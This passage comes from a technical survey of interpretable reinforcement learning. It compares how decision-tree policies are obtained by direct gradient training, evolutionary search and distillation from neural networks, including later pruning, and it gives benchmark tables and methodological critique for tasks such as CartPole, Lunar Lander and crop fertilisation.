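| Tiger and antelope | .27 | 1.00 | .19 | 1.00 |
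| Traffic lights | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | −37.2 |
| XOR | 997 | 1,000 | 997 | 488 |

Each method was run three times, so most of these differences are uncertain. DTPO leads by more than twice the combined published standard error on four tasks: 3D navigation, the tree-shaped network, tic-tac-toe and the tiger. VIPER leads by that much on two, Pendulum and the 12-by-12 lake.

VIPER had a poor expert on three of DTPO's four clear wins. The DQN it copied scored 0 in 3D navigation and .19 on the tiger task, and VIPER's trees scored about the same. The PPO network scored 53.2 and 1.00 on these tasks. VIPER has a variant for experts that output action probabilities, so it could have copied the PPO network, but Vos and Verwer did not test this. The results show that direct learning avoids dependence on one particular expert, but they leave open whether a small tree could have copied a better one.

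Tic-tac-toe gives the clearest evidence for direct learning. The DQN expert scored .98, but VIPER's tree scored only .67. DTPO found a tree of at most 16 leaves that scored .86, so the size limit explains at most part of VIPER's shortfall. The rest could come from the imitation gap or from greedy fitting, but we can't tell how much each contributed without a proven optimum at this size.

On Pendulum, by contrast, VIPER's tree scored −207, so a good tree with 16 leaves exists, but DTPO's tree scored more than 400 points lower. On the 12-by-12 lake, DTPO's tree scored .15 against .62 for VIPER's, even though VIPER is known to waste leaves there. The rare reward is probably the cause, since the PPO network scored only .01 without any size limit. A policy-gradient learner that seldom reaches the goal by chance has little to learn from, whatever form its policy takes.

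Vos and Verwer note that the trees' ranking tends to match the networks', with DTPO ahead of VIPER where PPO beats DQN. This pattern holds on 11 of the 17 tasks. On four tasks, the better tree outscored both networks by about 1 percent or less.

They then varied the limit on tree size, ran DTPO with batches of 50,000 steps and took the best of six runs. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal play on CartPole, eight on the smallest lake and 16 on Pendulum, but the swing-up task needed at least 64. VIPER was better on Pendulum with 8 and 16 leaves, and DTPO was better on the swing-up task with 16 to 128. The swing-up result at 16 leaves reverses the order in the table above, so the ranking on that task depends on batch size and on whether one reports the best run or the average. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally overall.

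### SYMPOL against distilled trees

Marton and colleagues tested the methods on five control tasks and five small grid puzzles from the MiniGrid collection. They trained each method in five runs of a million steps and averaged each result over five test episodes per run. The main baseline, labeled "copy" in the table, is a tree of depth 5 or 8 fitted to a PPO network. They also ran VIPER on the tasks with discrete actions.

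| Task | SYMPOL | Copy, depth 5 | Copy, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 500 steps | 500 | 446 | 476 | 457 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −200 | −169 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | – | – | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | – | – | −191 |
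| Empty room | .964 | .583 | .845 | .651 | .845 | .963 |
| Door and key | .959 | .958 | .961 | .958 | .963 | .963 |
| Lava gap, small | .951 | .951 | .951 | .948 | .948 | .951 |
| Lava gap, large | .953 | .458 | .799 | .456 | .801 | .760 |
| DistShift | .939 | .952 | .954 | .954 | .954 | .951 |

SYMPOL clearly leads on CartPole, Lunar Lander, Pendulum, the empty room and the large lava gap. On Acrobot, the deeper distilled tree scored slightly higher than SYMPOL, though the difference is not statistically significant. VIPER's depth-5 tree also did slightly better there with at most 63 nodes, while SYMPOL's trees for this task averaged 79.

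Tree size does not explain SYMPOL's leads on the control tasks. Its trees averaged 50.5 nodes over these five tasks, compared with 60.3 for the distilled trees of depth 5 and 291.6 for those of depth 8. On CartPole, Lunar Lander and Pendulum, SYMPOL did better than distilled trees about five to eight times as large.

The distillation method explains more of the results. Marton and colleagues describe it as a version of DAgger, but according to their appendix they fitted each tree to 25 episodes played by the network, about 12,500 state-action pairs. This leaves out DAgger's improvement on plain copying, which is to add states the student visits. For tasks with discrete actions this omission matters little, because VIPER adds such states and still scored about the same in most cases.

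VIPER cannot handle continuous actions, so plain copying was the only distillation baseline on Pendulum, where SYMPOL's lead is largest. The result from Vos and Verwer suggests that distillation would have won with a better setup. They used a version of Pendulum with two actions, full force in either direction, and VIPER copied an expert that had only those actions. Their trees scored −207 with at most 31 nodes, while SYMPOL's scored −323 with an average of 56. Both studies used the same simulation library, and an agent with continuous actions can always choose full force, so a smaller and better tree also existed for SYMPOL's task.

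No tree was usable on Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as solving the task. SYMPOL's tree scored −57, about 300 points below the network. The deeper distilled tree scored about 390 points below the network, so learning the tree directly closed roughly a quarter of that gap.

The large lava gap resembles DTPO's wins over a weak expert, since the network itself scored only .760. In the empty room, the network was almost perfect, and the loss came from copying it. The network's arbitrary choices among many equally short routes to the goal may be part of the reason, as in the four-cell grid world, but Marton and colleagues did not test this.

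Another of their experiments shows that experts with the same return can produce distilled trees of very different quality. They replaced PPO with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient method. The PPO and A2C networks both scored 500 on CartPole, but trees of depth 5 and 8 scored 446 and 476 when distilled from the PPO network and only 295 and 223 when distilled from the A2C network. SYMPOL still scored 500 with A2C. The researchers suspect that the A2C networks were harder to copy because they had settled less firmly on one way of acting, but they note that confirming this would take further experiments.

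### Measuring information loss

Marton defines information loss as the discrepancy between the policy an algorithm trains and the converted policy people apply. On CartPole, soft trees scored 500 before conversion into hard trees and 128 after it. On Pendulum, their score fell from −310 to −1,343. The hard trees were small, averaging 16.5 nodes across the five control tasks, but performed worse than the distilled trees on all of them.

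Marton and colleagues measured the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. They compared the trained policy's reward in validation with the applied policy's reward in testing. Values above 0.8 count as large.

| Method | Average Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| SYMPOL | −0.02 |
| Copy, depth 5 | 3.45 |
| Copy, depth 8 | 2.53 |
| Soft tree made hard | 3.13 |
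| Network, no conversion | 0.31 |

SYMPOL's result follows from its design, because the tree being trained is the same tree that people read. A useless tree trained this way would also have a value near zero. The design does guarantee that the training curve shows the performance of the tree itself, so an engineer does not discover a collapse after conversion.

Cohen's d is also a misleading measure of how much return is lost in conversion. On Lunar Lander, the reward fell from 256 to −197 with the shallower copy and to −150 with the deeper one. The deeper copy lost less but has a larger d (8.2 against 4.8) because its scores varied less. On CartPole, the deeper copy also lost less (24 points against 54) but has a larger d (1.2 against 0.6). The final returns are a better guide for choosing a policy.

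### Tuning, seeds and tree size

The developers of each gradient method ran its benchmark. Vos and Verwer report that the competing method won more tasks than their own, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. But they tried several learning rates and batch sizes while developing DTPO, and trained the DQN with the same settings for all 17 tasks. The DQN's average of 306 on CartPole suggests that those settings did not suit every task. Marton and colleagues cite the resulting VIPER score of 367 to support the higher scores they report for VIPER, but a tree that copies an expert scoring 306 is weak evidence of what distillation can do.

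For SYMPOL, the researchers tried 60 combinations of settings per task and kept the one whose tree earned the highest validation reward. They gave the network the same number of trials but chose its settings by the network's own reward. They did not tune for the distilled tree's reward, apart from trying two depths. It would be fairer to choose the network that yields the best small tree out of the 60, and the A2C result suggests that this could make a real difference.

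Five training runs are better than three, but still few. Each average uses 25 test scores, five from each trained policy, so the scores are not 25 independent trials of the method.

The DTPO benchmark limited all trees to 16 leaves, but the SYMPOL benchmark used a maximum depth of 7 for SYMPOL and depths of 5 and 8 for the distilled trees. The SYMPOL benchmark's node counts are also a problem, because SYMPOL's trees were pruned before the count and the distilled trees apparently were not. In the DTPO benchmark, Vos and Verwer replaced any group of leaves with the same action by a single leaf in both the DTPO and VIPER trees.

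Neither kind of tree in the SYMPOL benchmark is close to the smallest possible. On CartPole, SYMPOL's trees averaged 39 nodes and the shallower distilled trees 62, but a seven-node tree with four leaves can play almost perfectly. SYMPOL's objective does not reward small trees. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about trees small enough for a person to understand, and Marton and colleagues did not include DTPO, which enforces a size limit.

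The two methods also differ greatly in training time. SYMPOL trained for a million steps, which took about 30 seconds on most control tasks, nearly the same as a network. DTPO used 15 million steps and took between 0.6 and 2.2 hours per task on one processor core. VIPER took about seven hours on most tasks, nearly all of it for training the DQN, though Vos and Verwer expect a better implementation to reduce this considerably.

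### Later work and continuous actions

Marton's 2026 thesis repeats the SYMPOL results and acknowledges that training can still become unstable. Trees deeper than about ten levels are also a problem, because the full tree doubles in size with every level even when the task needs only one long branch. Instability is the more serious limit for someone who wants a small tree.

Yang (October 2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, deploys a soft tree without converting it to a hard tree, and penalizes tests that spread their weight over many features. In CartPole, the effective number of features per test fell from 2.9 to 1.6, and the policy still scored at least 475 points in every evaluation episode of the run shown. However, a reader must weigh all branches of such a tree at once. The reinforcement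 learning experiments used two seeds and no distilled tree, so they provide no evidence about which approach gives better hard trees.

Ordinary trees are also limited when actions are continuous, because each leaf holds one fixed number. A tree with eight leaves can therefore apply only eight different forces. Students at Delft University of Technology worked on both approaches to this problem. Kaptein (2025) extended DTPO to continuous actions, while Cichocki (2025), in *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, distilled neural networks into regression trees.

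*SPLIT-PO*, a third Delft thesis (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), puts a linear formula in each leaf and lets training switch off tests that the policy does not need. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the policy scored 130 when each formula could use one feature, 245 with two and 285 with all of them, against 287 for a neural network. The thesis has no distilled baseline. Hellouin de Menibus had ten weeks for the work and reports occasional instability.

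The best of these policies had a single leaf, so it was one linear formula with no tests. A task that one weighted sum of features can solve is poorly suited to trees that test one feature at a time, as those of SYMPOL and the distilled trees do. This form of tree probably lowered their Lunar Lander scores more than the choice between direct learning and distillation did, though the comparison is only suggestive because SYMPOL's version of the task has discrete actions.

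## Evolutionary search for tree policies

Evolutionary methods need neither a gradient nor a model of the task. Each tree in the population controls the agent for some episodes and receives a score, called its fitness, based on the return. Because the search scores whole trees, the fitness can also directly reward small trees. The drawback is that every candidate needs its own simulated episodes.

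### From a list of integers to a tree

*Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) uses evolution to choose the tree's tests and Q-learning to choose the action in each leaf. The tests are evolved by grammatical evolution, which *Rule-based Evolutionary Bayesian Learning* (2022) describes as combining a grammar, an objective to minimize and a population-based search. The grammar lists the permitted ways to build a tree. A genome is a list of integers, each of which determines one choice in the grammar. When a choice has n options, the program divides the integer by n and uses the remainder to select one.

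A toy grammar for the grid world could have these rules:

- A tree has the form "if test, then branch, else branch".
- A test consists of a feature, a comparison and a threshold.
- The feature is x (0) or y (1).
- The comparison is "less than" (0) or "greater than" (1).
- The threshold is 0.5 (0), 1 (1) or 1.5 (2).
- A branch is a leaf (0) or another tree (1).

An example genome is 14, 8, 10, 6, 20, 23, 4, 7, 12, 30. The first two rules offer no choice, so they use no integers.

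| Integer | Choice | Options | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Feature | 2 | 0 | x |
| 8 | Comparison | 2 | 0 | less than |
| 10 | Threshold | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Branch if true | 2 | 0 | leaf |
| 20 | Branch if false | 2 | 0 | leaf |

The result is the test x < 1 with two leaves, which is the right structure for an optimal policy. The last five integers have no effect.

A mutation replaces some integers at random. If 14 becomes 15, the test changes to y < 1, which is equally good. If 20 becomes 21, the second leaf turns into a new tree, and the five unused integers supply its test, y < 1, and its two leaves. If 6 becomes 7, the first leaf turns into a tree, every later integer takes on a new meaning, and the genome runs out before the tree is complete. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, Longobardi and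 Iacca, 2025) applies the same method and gives genomes that run out a low fitness. Custode and Iacca use genomes of 100 or 1,024 integers, and a new genome replaces its parent only if it has a higher fitness.

### Q-learning in the leaves

The genome fixes the tests but not the actions. The agent learns those while the tree is in control:

1. On the simpler tasks, each leaf starts with a random Q-value between −1 and 1 for every action.
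2. When a state reaches leaf ℓ, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value there and occasionally a random one.
3. The leaf updates its estimate for that action a, where r is the reward, α the learning rate and ℓ′ the leaf that the next state reaches:

   Q(ℓ, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(ℓ, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(ℓ′, a′))

4. After a set number of episodes, the average return becomes the tree's fitness.

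Offspring inherit the integers but not the learned Q-values.

A leaf covers several states, so its Q-values average over them, as the estimates in an iterative bounding MDP do. Here, though, the tests stay fixed while the leaves learn, and evolution discards trees on which learning goes wrong. Learning can still go wrong late in training. With oblique trees on MountainCar, two of ten runs scored −200 in testing, the worst possible result. Custode and Iacca found that a late update had changed the preferred action in one leaf. When they reversed the change, the two trees scored −112.6 and −107.5.

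### Results on control tasks

Custode and Iacca ran each setup ten times and tested the best tree from each run on 100 new episodes. The episode counts below are the population size times the number of generations times the episodes per tree. A run counts as solved if its average score is at least 475 on CartPole, −110 on MountainCar or 200 on Lunar Lander.

| Task and type of tree | Episodes per run | Runs solved | Average score | Best tree |
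|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, axis-aligned | 200,000 | 10 | 497.3 | 2 tests, 500 |
| CartPole, oblique | 100,000 | 9 | 495.7 | 1 test, 500 |
| MountainCar, axis-aligned | 2 million | 7 | −108.2 | 6 tests, −101.7 |
| MountainCar, oblique | 4 million | 4 | −128.3 | 2 tests, −106.0 |
| Lunar Lander, oblique | up to 10 million | 10 | 246.1 | 4 tests, 272.1 |

One of the best CartPole trees pushes the cart left if the pole's angular velocity is below 0.074 and its angle is below 0.022, and right otherwise. The standard 500-step limit hides differences between such trees. When Custode and Iacca raised it to 10,000 steps, the ten axis-aligned trees averaged between 689 and 5,846 steps, while eight of the ten oblique trees never dropped the pole.

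On Lunar Lander, none of the settings tried produced satisfactory axis-aligned trees. The best oblique tree found has only four tests, but each weighs all eight features, so a person would have to work with 32 coefficients.

They also evolved the leaf actions instead of learning them with Q-learning. On Lunar Lander, the number of solved runs fell from ten to six. On CartPole, all ten axis-aligned trees scored a perfect 500 in training but averaged 471 in testing, compared with 497 for trees with Q-learning. Each tree's fitness was based on ten episodes, so the search could favor trees that happened to do well in those episodes. On MountainCar, Q-learning made no significant difference.

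These trees performed about as well as neural networks. On Lunar Lander, the best evolved tree scored 272, and the best network in the comparison scored 278. But most of the networks' scores came from other papers and public code repositories. The comparison also did not include an axis-aligned tree distilled with DAgger or VIPER, so it does not show whether distillation would have found equally small trees with fewer episodes.

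Custode and Iacca (2023) later added a pandemic-control task. *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Custode, 2023) extended the approach to continuous actions, teams of agents and pipelines that process images. *Quality–diversity optimization of decision trees for interpretable reinforcement learning* (Ferigo, Custode and Iacca, 2023) kept an archive of good trees that differ from one another. On two benchmark tasks, this converged faster than searching for the highest score alone.

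### MENS-DT-RL and a head start from imitation

Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, presents MENS-DT-RL, which Costa and colleagues first published in 2024. It has no grammar and no Q-learning. Mutations edit an axis-aligned tree directly, for instance by shifting a threshold, changing a leaf's action, inserting a test or replacing a node with one of its subtrees. The fitness comes from 100 episodes:

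fitness = average return − standard deviation of the return − α · number of nodes

The second term favors trees that perform consistently, and the third favors small ones.

Costa compared three starting populations. The first contains only random trees of depth 3. The second also includes a tree fitted to a neural network with DAgger and CART. In the third, that tree first goes through Reward Pruning, which works from the bottom up, trying to replace each inner node with its left or right subtree. It keeps a replacement if either the fitness or the share of successful episodes is at least as high as before. Since fitness includes size, pruning can produce a smaller tree with a slightly lower return.

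The table shows the share of successful episodes and the number of nodes, including leaves, both averaged over 50 runs (30 for the maize task). In the maize task, the agent decides each day how much nitrogen to give a simulated field.

| Task | Network | Random start | Imitated tree | Imitated and pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 | 1.00, 6.4 nodes | 1.00, 6.8 nodes | 1.00, 6.9 nodes |
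| MountainCar | .39 | .28, 7.4 nodes | .74, 7.0 nodes | .74, 7.1 nodes |
| Lunar Lander | .97 | .00, 5.8 nodes | .92, 278.8 nodes | .84, 50.0 nodes |
| Maize | .80 | .35, 12.1 nodes | .80, 69.7 nodes | .79, 9.9 nodes |

Imitation was unnecessary on CartPole but helped greatly on the other three tasks. On MountainCar, the evolved trees succeeded almost twice as often as the network that supplied the starting tree, so a mediocre expert was enough to start the search, and optimizing the return then let the trees surpass it. The best MountainCar runs from all three starting points found nine-node trees with a success rate of 1.00, so good results were possible without the expert but more frequent with it.

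On Lunar Lander, the random start failed completely. The size penalty made matters worse because α was 2 on this task. Calculated from average scores, the fitness of a 279-node tree that usually lands well is about −371, while that of a six-node tree that crashes is about −96. Pruning the imitated tree first reduces this disadvantage. The best result was a 37-node tree that averaged 238 points and succeeded in 91 percent of episodes. No tree in the benchmark by Marton and colleagues scored close to this, so axis-aligned tests alone cannot explain the low scores there.

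The best maize tree has five nodes and uses only the plants' growth stage. It adds about 14 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each day during one stage, around the start of flowering, and almost none otherwise. It succeeded in 83 percent of episodes, compared with 80 percent for the network and 59 percent for a fixed schedule based on an agronomic experiment. The pruned trees were already so good on this task that evolution improved them more slowly than it improved the other starting populations, so imitation and pruning probably account for much of the best tree's performance.

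Costa also removed terms from the fitness function on MountainCar. Without the size penalty, trees grew from about 7 nodes to between 20 and 25. The evidence for the standard deviation term is mixed. When the search started from an imitated tree, dropping that term alone lowered the success rate from .74 to .40, but dropping it and the size penalty together raised the rate to .81.

*Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) had earlier combined the two approaches in a similar way. It first fits a tree with nonlinear tests to an expert, then keeps the tree's structure and adjusts its coefficients while the tree controls the agent. In one task, the adjusted tree never used one of its three actions in 10,000 steps, so several of its tests were redundant and a single rule remained. The rule is short, but it contains a cube root, so it is not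 easy to work out by hand.

### Scheduling in a supply chain

Genetti and colleagues tested the method of Custode and Iacca on two supply-chain problems, giving every algorithm 5,000 simulations and ten runs. In the first problem, a fictional company decides which of 100 orders to outsource. The evolved trees earned about as much as a policy network trained with PPO, with no significant difference on any of three order lists. A genetic algorithm that optimized each list as a whole earned 1 to 3 percent more, but it must be rerun when new orders arrive, whereas a tree can be applied to them directly. The best tree on one list outsources any order that needs more than four units of a certain component.

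The second problem uses the production process of an Italian manufacturer of laser-cutting machines. The policy gives each order a priority, and the aim is to finish all orders as early as possible. The table shows the average completion time, where lower is better. The fourth column gives results for trees evolved by genetic programming, without Q-learning in the leaves.

| Orders | Random search | Earliest due date first | PPO network | Trees without Q-learning | Trees with Q-learning |
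|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both machine families | 452.6 | 462 | 451.7 | 451.7 | 454.8 |
| First family only | 436.9 | 445 | 436.8 | 436.2 | 439.1 |
| Second family only | 458.2 | 461 | 457.4 | 457.7 | 460.9 |
| One-year plan | 518.6 | 482 | 478.5 | 475.4 | 489.5 |
| Company data, 2021–2024 | 2,055 | 1,510 | 1,873 | 1,565 | 1,737 |

Genetti and colleagues conclude that interpretable trees perform on par with black-box methods and sometimes better. That holds for the company's orders, where both kinds of tree beat PPO. On the four generated data sets, the trees with Q-learning did slightly worse than PPO, and on three of them even random search over whole schedules did better. Trees without Q-learning produced schedules that finished earlier on all five data sets, so learning the leaf actions did not help here as it had on Lunar Lander. On the company data, the rule of taking the earliest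 due date first beat every algorithm. Nobody distilled the PPO network into a tree, although doing so would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Evolving rule lists with BASIL

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered rule lists. Each rule has an action and one or more comparisons that must all be true for the rule to apply. The agent takes the action of the first rule that applies, or a default action if none does. Such a list is equivalent to a decision tree. A list's fitness is its average return over five episodes minus a penalty for each comparison. An archive keeps the best list for each combination of length and average threshold, and supplies the parents of the next generation.

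On CartPole, a typical run found a perfect policy in five generations and under four seconds, using about 5,000 episodes. The policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and left otherwise. One of Costa's best trees has the same form, with thresholds of −0.015 and −0.30.

The complexity penalty evidently left redundant parts in the lists for the other two tasks. The MountainCar list has five rules and seven comparisons, but the first rule accelerates right whenever the car is moving right, and in practice the remaining rules always accelerate left, so a single velocity test would do the same. The Acrobot list contains a duplicate comparison, and its last rule has the same action as the default.

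Shahnazari and colleagues report scores of −88.7 for the MountainCar list and −75.1 for the Acrobot list, both better than those of the deep Q-network they trained. These scores come from typical single runs rather than averages over random seeds. The MountainCar score is also much better than the roughly −102 achieved by the best trees from Custode and Iacca and from Costa, which have several tests. A small number of favorable starting positions may explain this difference. Like the supply-chain study, this one did not include a distilled policy for comparison.

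### Simulation costs and variation between runs

Evolution can need many environment steps even on easy tasks. Custode and Iacca allowed 200,000 CartPole episodes for each axis-aligned run, or up to 100 million steps, compared with 15 million for DTPO and one million for SYMPOL. BASIL used 5,000 episodes, which shows that search can find a good tree much sooner when two tests are enough.

With more features, a random mutation is more likely to pick the wrong one, but the size of the smallest good tree seems to affect the search more. Maize has 12 features, yet a search from a random start found a five-node tree with a success rate of .70. Lunar Lander has eight features, and no search from a random start found a tree with a success rate above .1. Costa explains that good Lunar Lander trees need many nodes and that small changes easily break them, so the search rarely finds one from scratch.

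Results also vary from run to run. Costa regards this as partly an advantage, because an engineer can choose among different trees that perform equally well. But the variation also means that the best tree is a poor guide to what a single run will produce. From a random start on maize, the best tree succeeded in 70 percent of episodes and the average tree in 35 percent. Getting the best of 30 trees takes 30 runs, so a fair comparison would allow distillation the same number of attempts.

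## How small distilled trees can be made

In many earlier comparisons, researchers used one expert and a few distillation attempts, and they rarely tried to make the distilled tree as small as possible. Distillation compares more favorably when they fit many trees and keep the best, prune a large tree, or consider reward when choosing splits.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to already trained neural networks from a public collection. They used 16 environments: eight control tasks such as CartPole and Lunar Lander, four simulated robots from the physics engine MuJoCo, and four Atari games with object positions as features. The small policies belonged to 15 classes: linear policies, five sizes each of axis-aligned and oblique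 trees (from 4 to 128 nodes), and four sizes of very small neural network. About 35,000 of the policies were for the control tasks and only 400 for the Atari games, so there is much less evidence on games.

DAgger produced better students than plain copying on the control tasks and the robots, even with the same number of samples. This is further evidence that the SYMPOL benchmark, which used plain copying for continuous actions, understates how well distillation works with them. On the Atari games, VIPER's weighting did better than DAgger, although *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, by several of the same researchers, found no such advantage. Averaged over all classes, the students came close to their experts on the control tasks but fell far short of them on the robots and games.

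### Measuring simulatability without people

Simulatability covers both working out a single action and reading the whole policy, so Kohler and colleagues measured the time a computer needs to choose an action and the size of the policy's program in bytes.

Both measurements depend on how the program is written. A neural network usually runs through a library that multiplies whole tables of numbers at once, so a network with 400 weights can take about as long as one with 40. To make the comparison fair, the researchers "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, with each multiplication, addition and comparison written out and run in sequence. An unfolded linear policy for the grid world would use eight multiplications to score the four actions and then find the highest score, while the optimal tree makes one comparison.

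Before unfolding, policies of the same class had almost the same running time and program size regardless of their number of parameters. This contradicts studies in which people found larger models harder to understand. After unfolding, trees ran faster than neural networks with a similar number of parameters, but the networks' programs could be shorter.

These proxies are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure a computer's work. A processor multiplies two decimals almost as easily as it compares them, but people find multiplication harder, so step time probably understates how much easier trees are to work through by hand. Program size also includes indentation, which in Python's usual style is four spaces per nested level, so a long, one-sided tree takes more bytes than a balanced tree with the same number of tests. Studies that ask people directly provide more relevant evidence.

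### Which class suits which task

For each environment, Kohler and colleagues kept the highest-scoring policy of each class and ran it for 100 new episodes. The best balance of reward and simplicity came from a small neural network on Lunar Lander and from a tree on Pong. Neural networks tended to perform best on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games.

None of the students solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features, but fairly simple policies solved Pong, with 20 features, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17. The researchers also trained a model to predict the proxies from properties of the environment. The number of features accounted for 81 percent of the model's importance scores for step time and 36 percent for program size. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 environments.

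The form of the tests also matters. INTERPRETER, the distillation method in the earlier paper, lets a node test either one feature or the difference between two, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. An axis-aligned tree, which tests only one feature per node, has to approximate such a comparison with a series of thresholds. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched or beat their experts on six of eight Atari games, while no axis-aligned tree came close even with many nodes. On the robots, INTERPRETER's trees matched the experts for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2D and Hopper.

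In a simulated maize field, a tree with only five tests reproduced a human expert's fertilizer rule exactly. However, one test checks whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. This difference is easy to compute but has no obvious meaning, so even a short tree can be hard to interpret.

### Pruning a large tree

CART keeps splitting a leaf until its labels all match or the tree reaches its size limit. When Farooq and Iqbal raised the depth of their drone trees from 15 to 20, the number of tests grew from about 1,800 to 4,200. Much of this growth can be unnecessary. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), distilled CartPole trees reached the maximum return of 200 at every depth from 2 to 9 except 3.

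Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allow this growth at first and then prune the tree. They distilled ten experts with INTERPRETER's method, allowing up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows average returns before pruning.

| Task | Expert | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
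| Lunar Lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44 percent of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and 54 percent on Walker2D. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few, since both robots have six motors and each leaf of an ordinary tree can store only one fixed combination of six forces. The limit on leaves does not fully explain the loss, because INTERPRETER reports that much smaller trees matched their expert on HalfCheetah. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's expert achieved, so a tree can "solve" the task despite a large loss.

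Ringer and Tokic then compared three ways of pruning:

- Max-depth pruning cuts the tree at a given depth and puts the most common action below each cut into a new leaf.
- Max-impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its training states have the same action.
- Decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning (DACP) removes the nodes that the agent visits least, provided that the return stays high enough.

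After each step, they also merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, which changes nothing about the policy.

Max-depth and max-impurity pruning ignore reward. If 95 percent of the states in a node call for "left", max-impurity pruning may remove the test that picks out the other 5 percent, even if going left there ends the episode. Visit counts have the same weakness, since the agent may seldom need an emergency manoeuvre, so DACP runs every pruned tree in the environment. It accepts the tree only if its return is at least

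R_min = min( max(R_last − Δ, Φ), R_base − Δ )

Here R_base is the original tree's return, R_last is the return after the previous accepted step, Δ is the permitted loss per step, and Φ is an absolute floor. Suppose R_base is 236.5, Δ is 5 percent of it, and Φ is 80 percent of it. The first pruned tree then needs a return of at least 224.7. If it scores 226.9, the next one needs at least 215.1, and the requirement can fall as low as 189.2 over later steps. The last term keeps one lucky high score from making later pruning impossible.

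DACP removes nodes in batches to save simulations. If a batch fails the test, DACP splits it in half and tries each half, repeating this until it has isolated the nodes that the tree needs. Unlike the formula, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the smaller of the floor and R_last − Δ, so the return could fall below the floor in small steps.

DACP did best on most tasks. On CartPole, it reduced the tree to six leaves without lowering the return, close to the four leaves that Vos and Verwer found sufficient for near-optimal play. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the results were less regular:

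| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87 percent of the original return with 3 percent of the leaves, and scored far higher than the tree with 116. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, but scores also vary greatly between episodes, so the 32-leaf tree needs to be tested again before anyone relies on its score. DACP gives no guarantee about how much return is lost, unlike the exact method that Andriushchenko and colleagues use to shrink trees.

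### Trees that score higher than their experts

On the discrete version of Lunar Lander, the distilled tree scored 233 and its expert scored 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the expert was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. It is at least as likely that the expert's score was measured too low. The model card for Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing LunarLander-v2*, which shares the expert's name, gives an average of 233.56, almost exactly the tree's score. So the tree may have copied the expert well without improving on it.

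A study of power grids offers better evidence that a student can outperform its expert. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO network to prevent overloads in a simulated 14-substation grid by changing how lines and equipment connect. They then fitted a 100-leaf tree to states in which at least one line carried more than 85 percent of its limit. In 100 new episodes, the tree averaged a reward of 5,584 and the network 4,530. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

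Dmitruka and Freivalds give two plausible reasons why the tree outperformed the network. Training had stopped early, so the network still spread its probability over several actions and sometimes took a poor one, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree also used all its leaves on stressed states, where decisions matter. Running the network so that it always took its most probable action would show how much of the gain came from removing randomness, but they report only one version of the network.

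The task also suited a small tree. Of 219 possible actions, the network mostly used two, and one leaf near the top of the tree covered 89.6 percent of the training samples. A random forest with about 190,000 nodes earned almost the same reward as the single tree, so the extra capacity made little difference to reward. A tree with far fewer than 100 leaves might have done as well. The tree earned a high reward but still took risks, briefly pushing one line above 120 percent of its limit in an episode that it completed.

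### Choosing splits by the expert's advantage

Pruning repairs a tree after CART has chosen its splits by agreement with the expert. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, change how the splits are chosen. They use the expert's advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the change in return if the agent takes action a once in state s and then lets the expert take over. For an optimal expert, the advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

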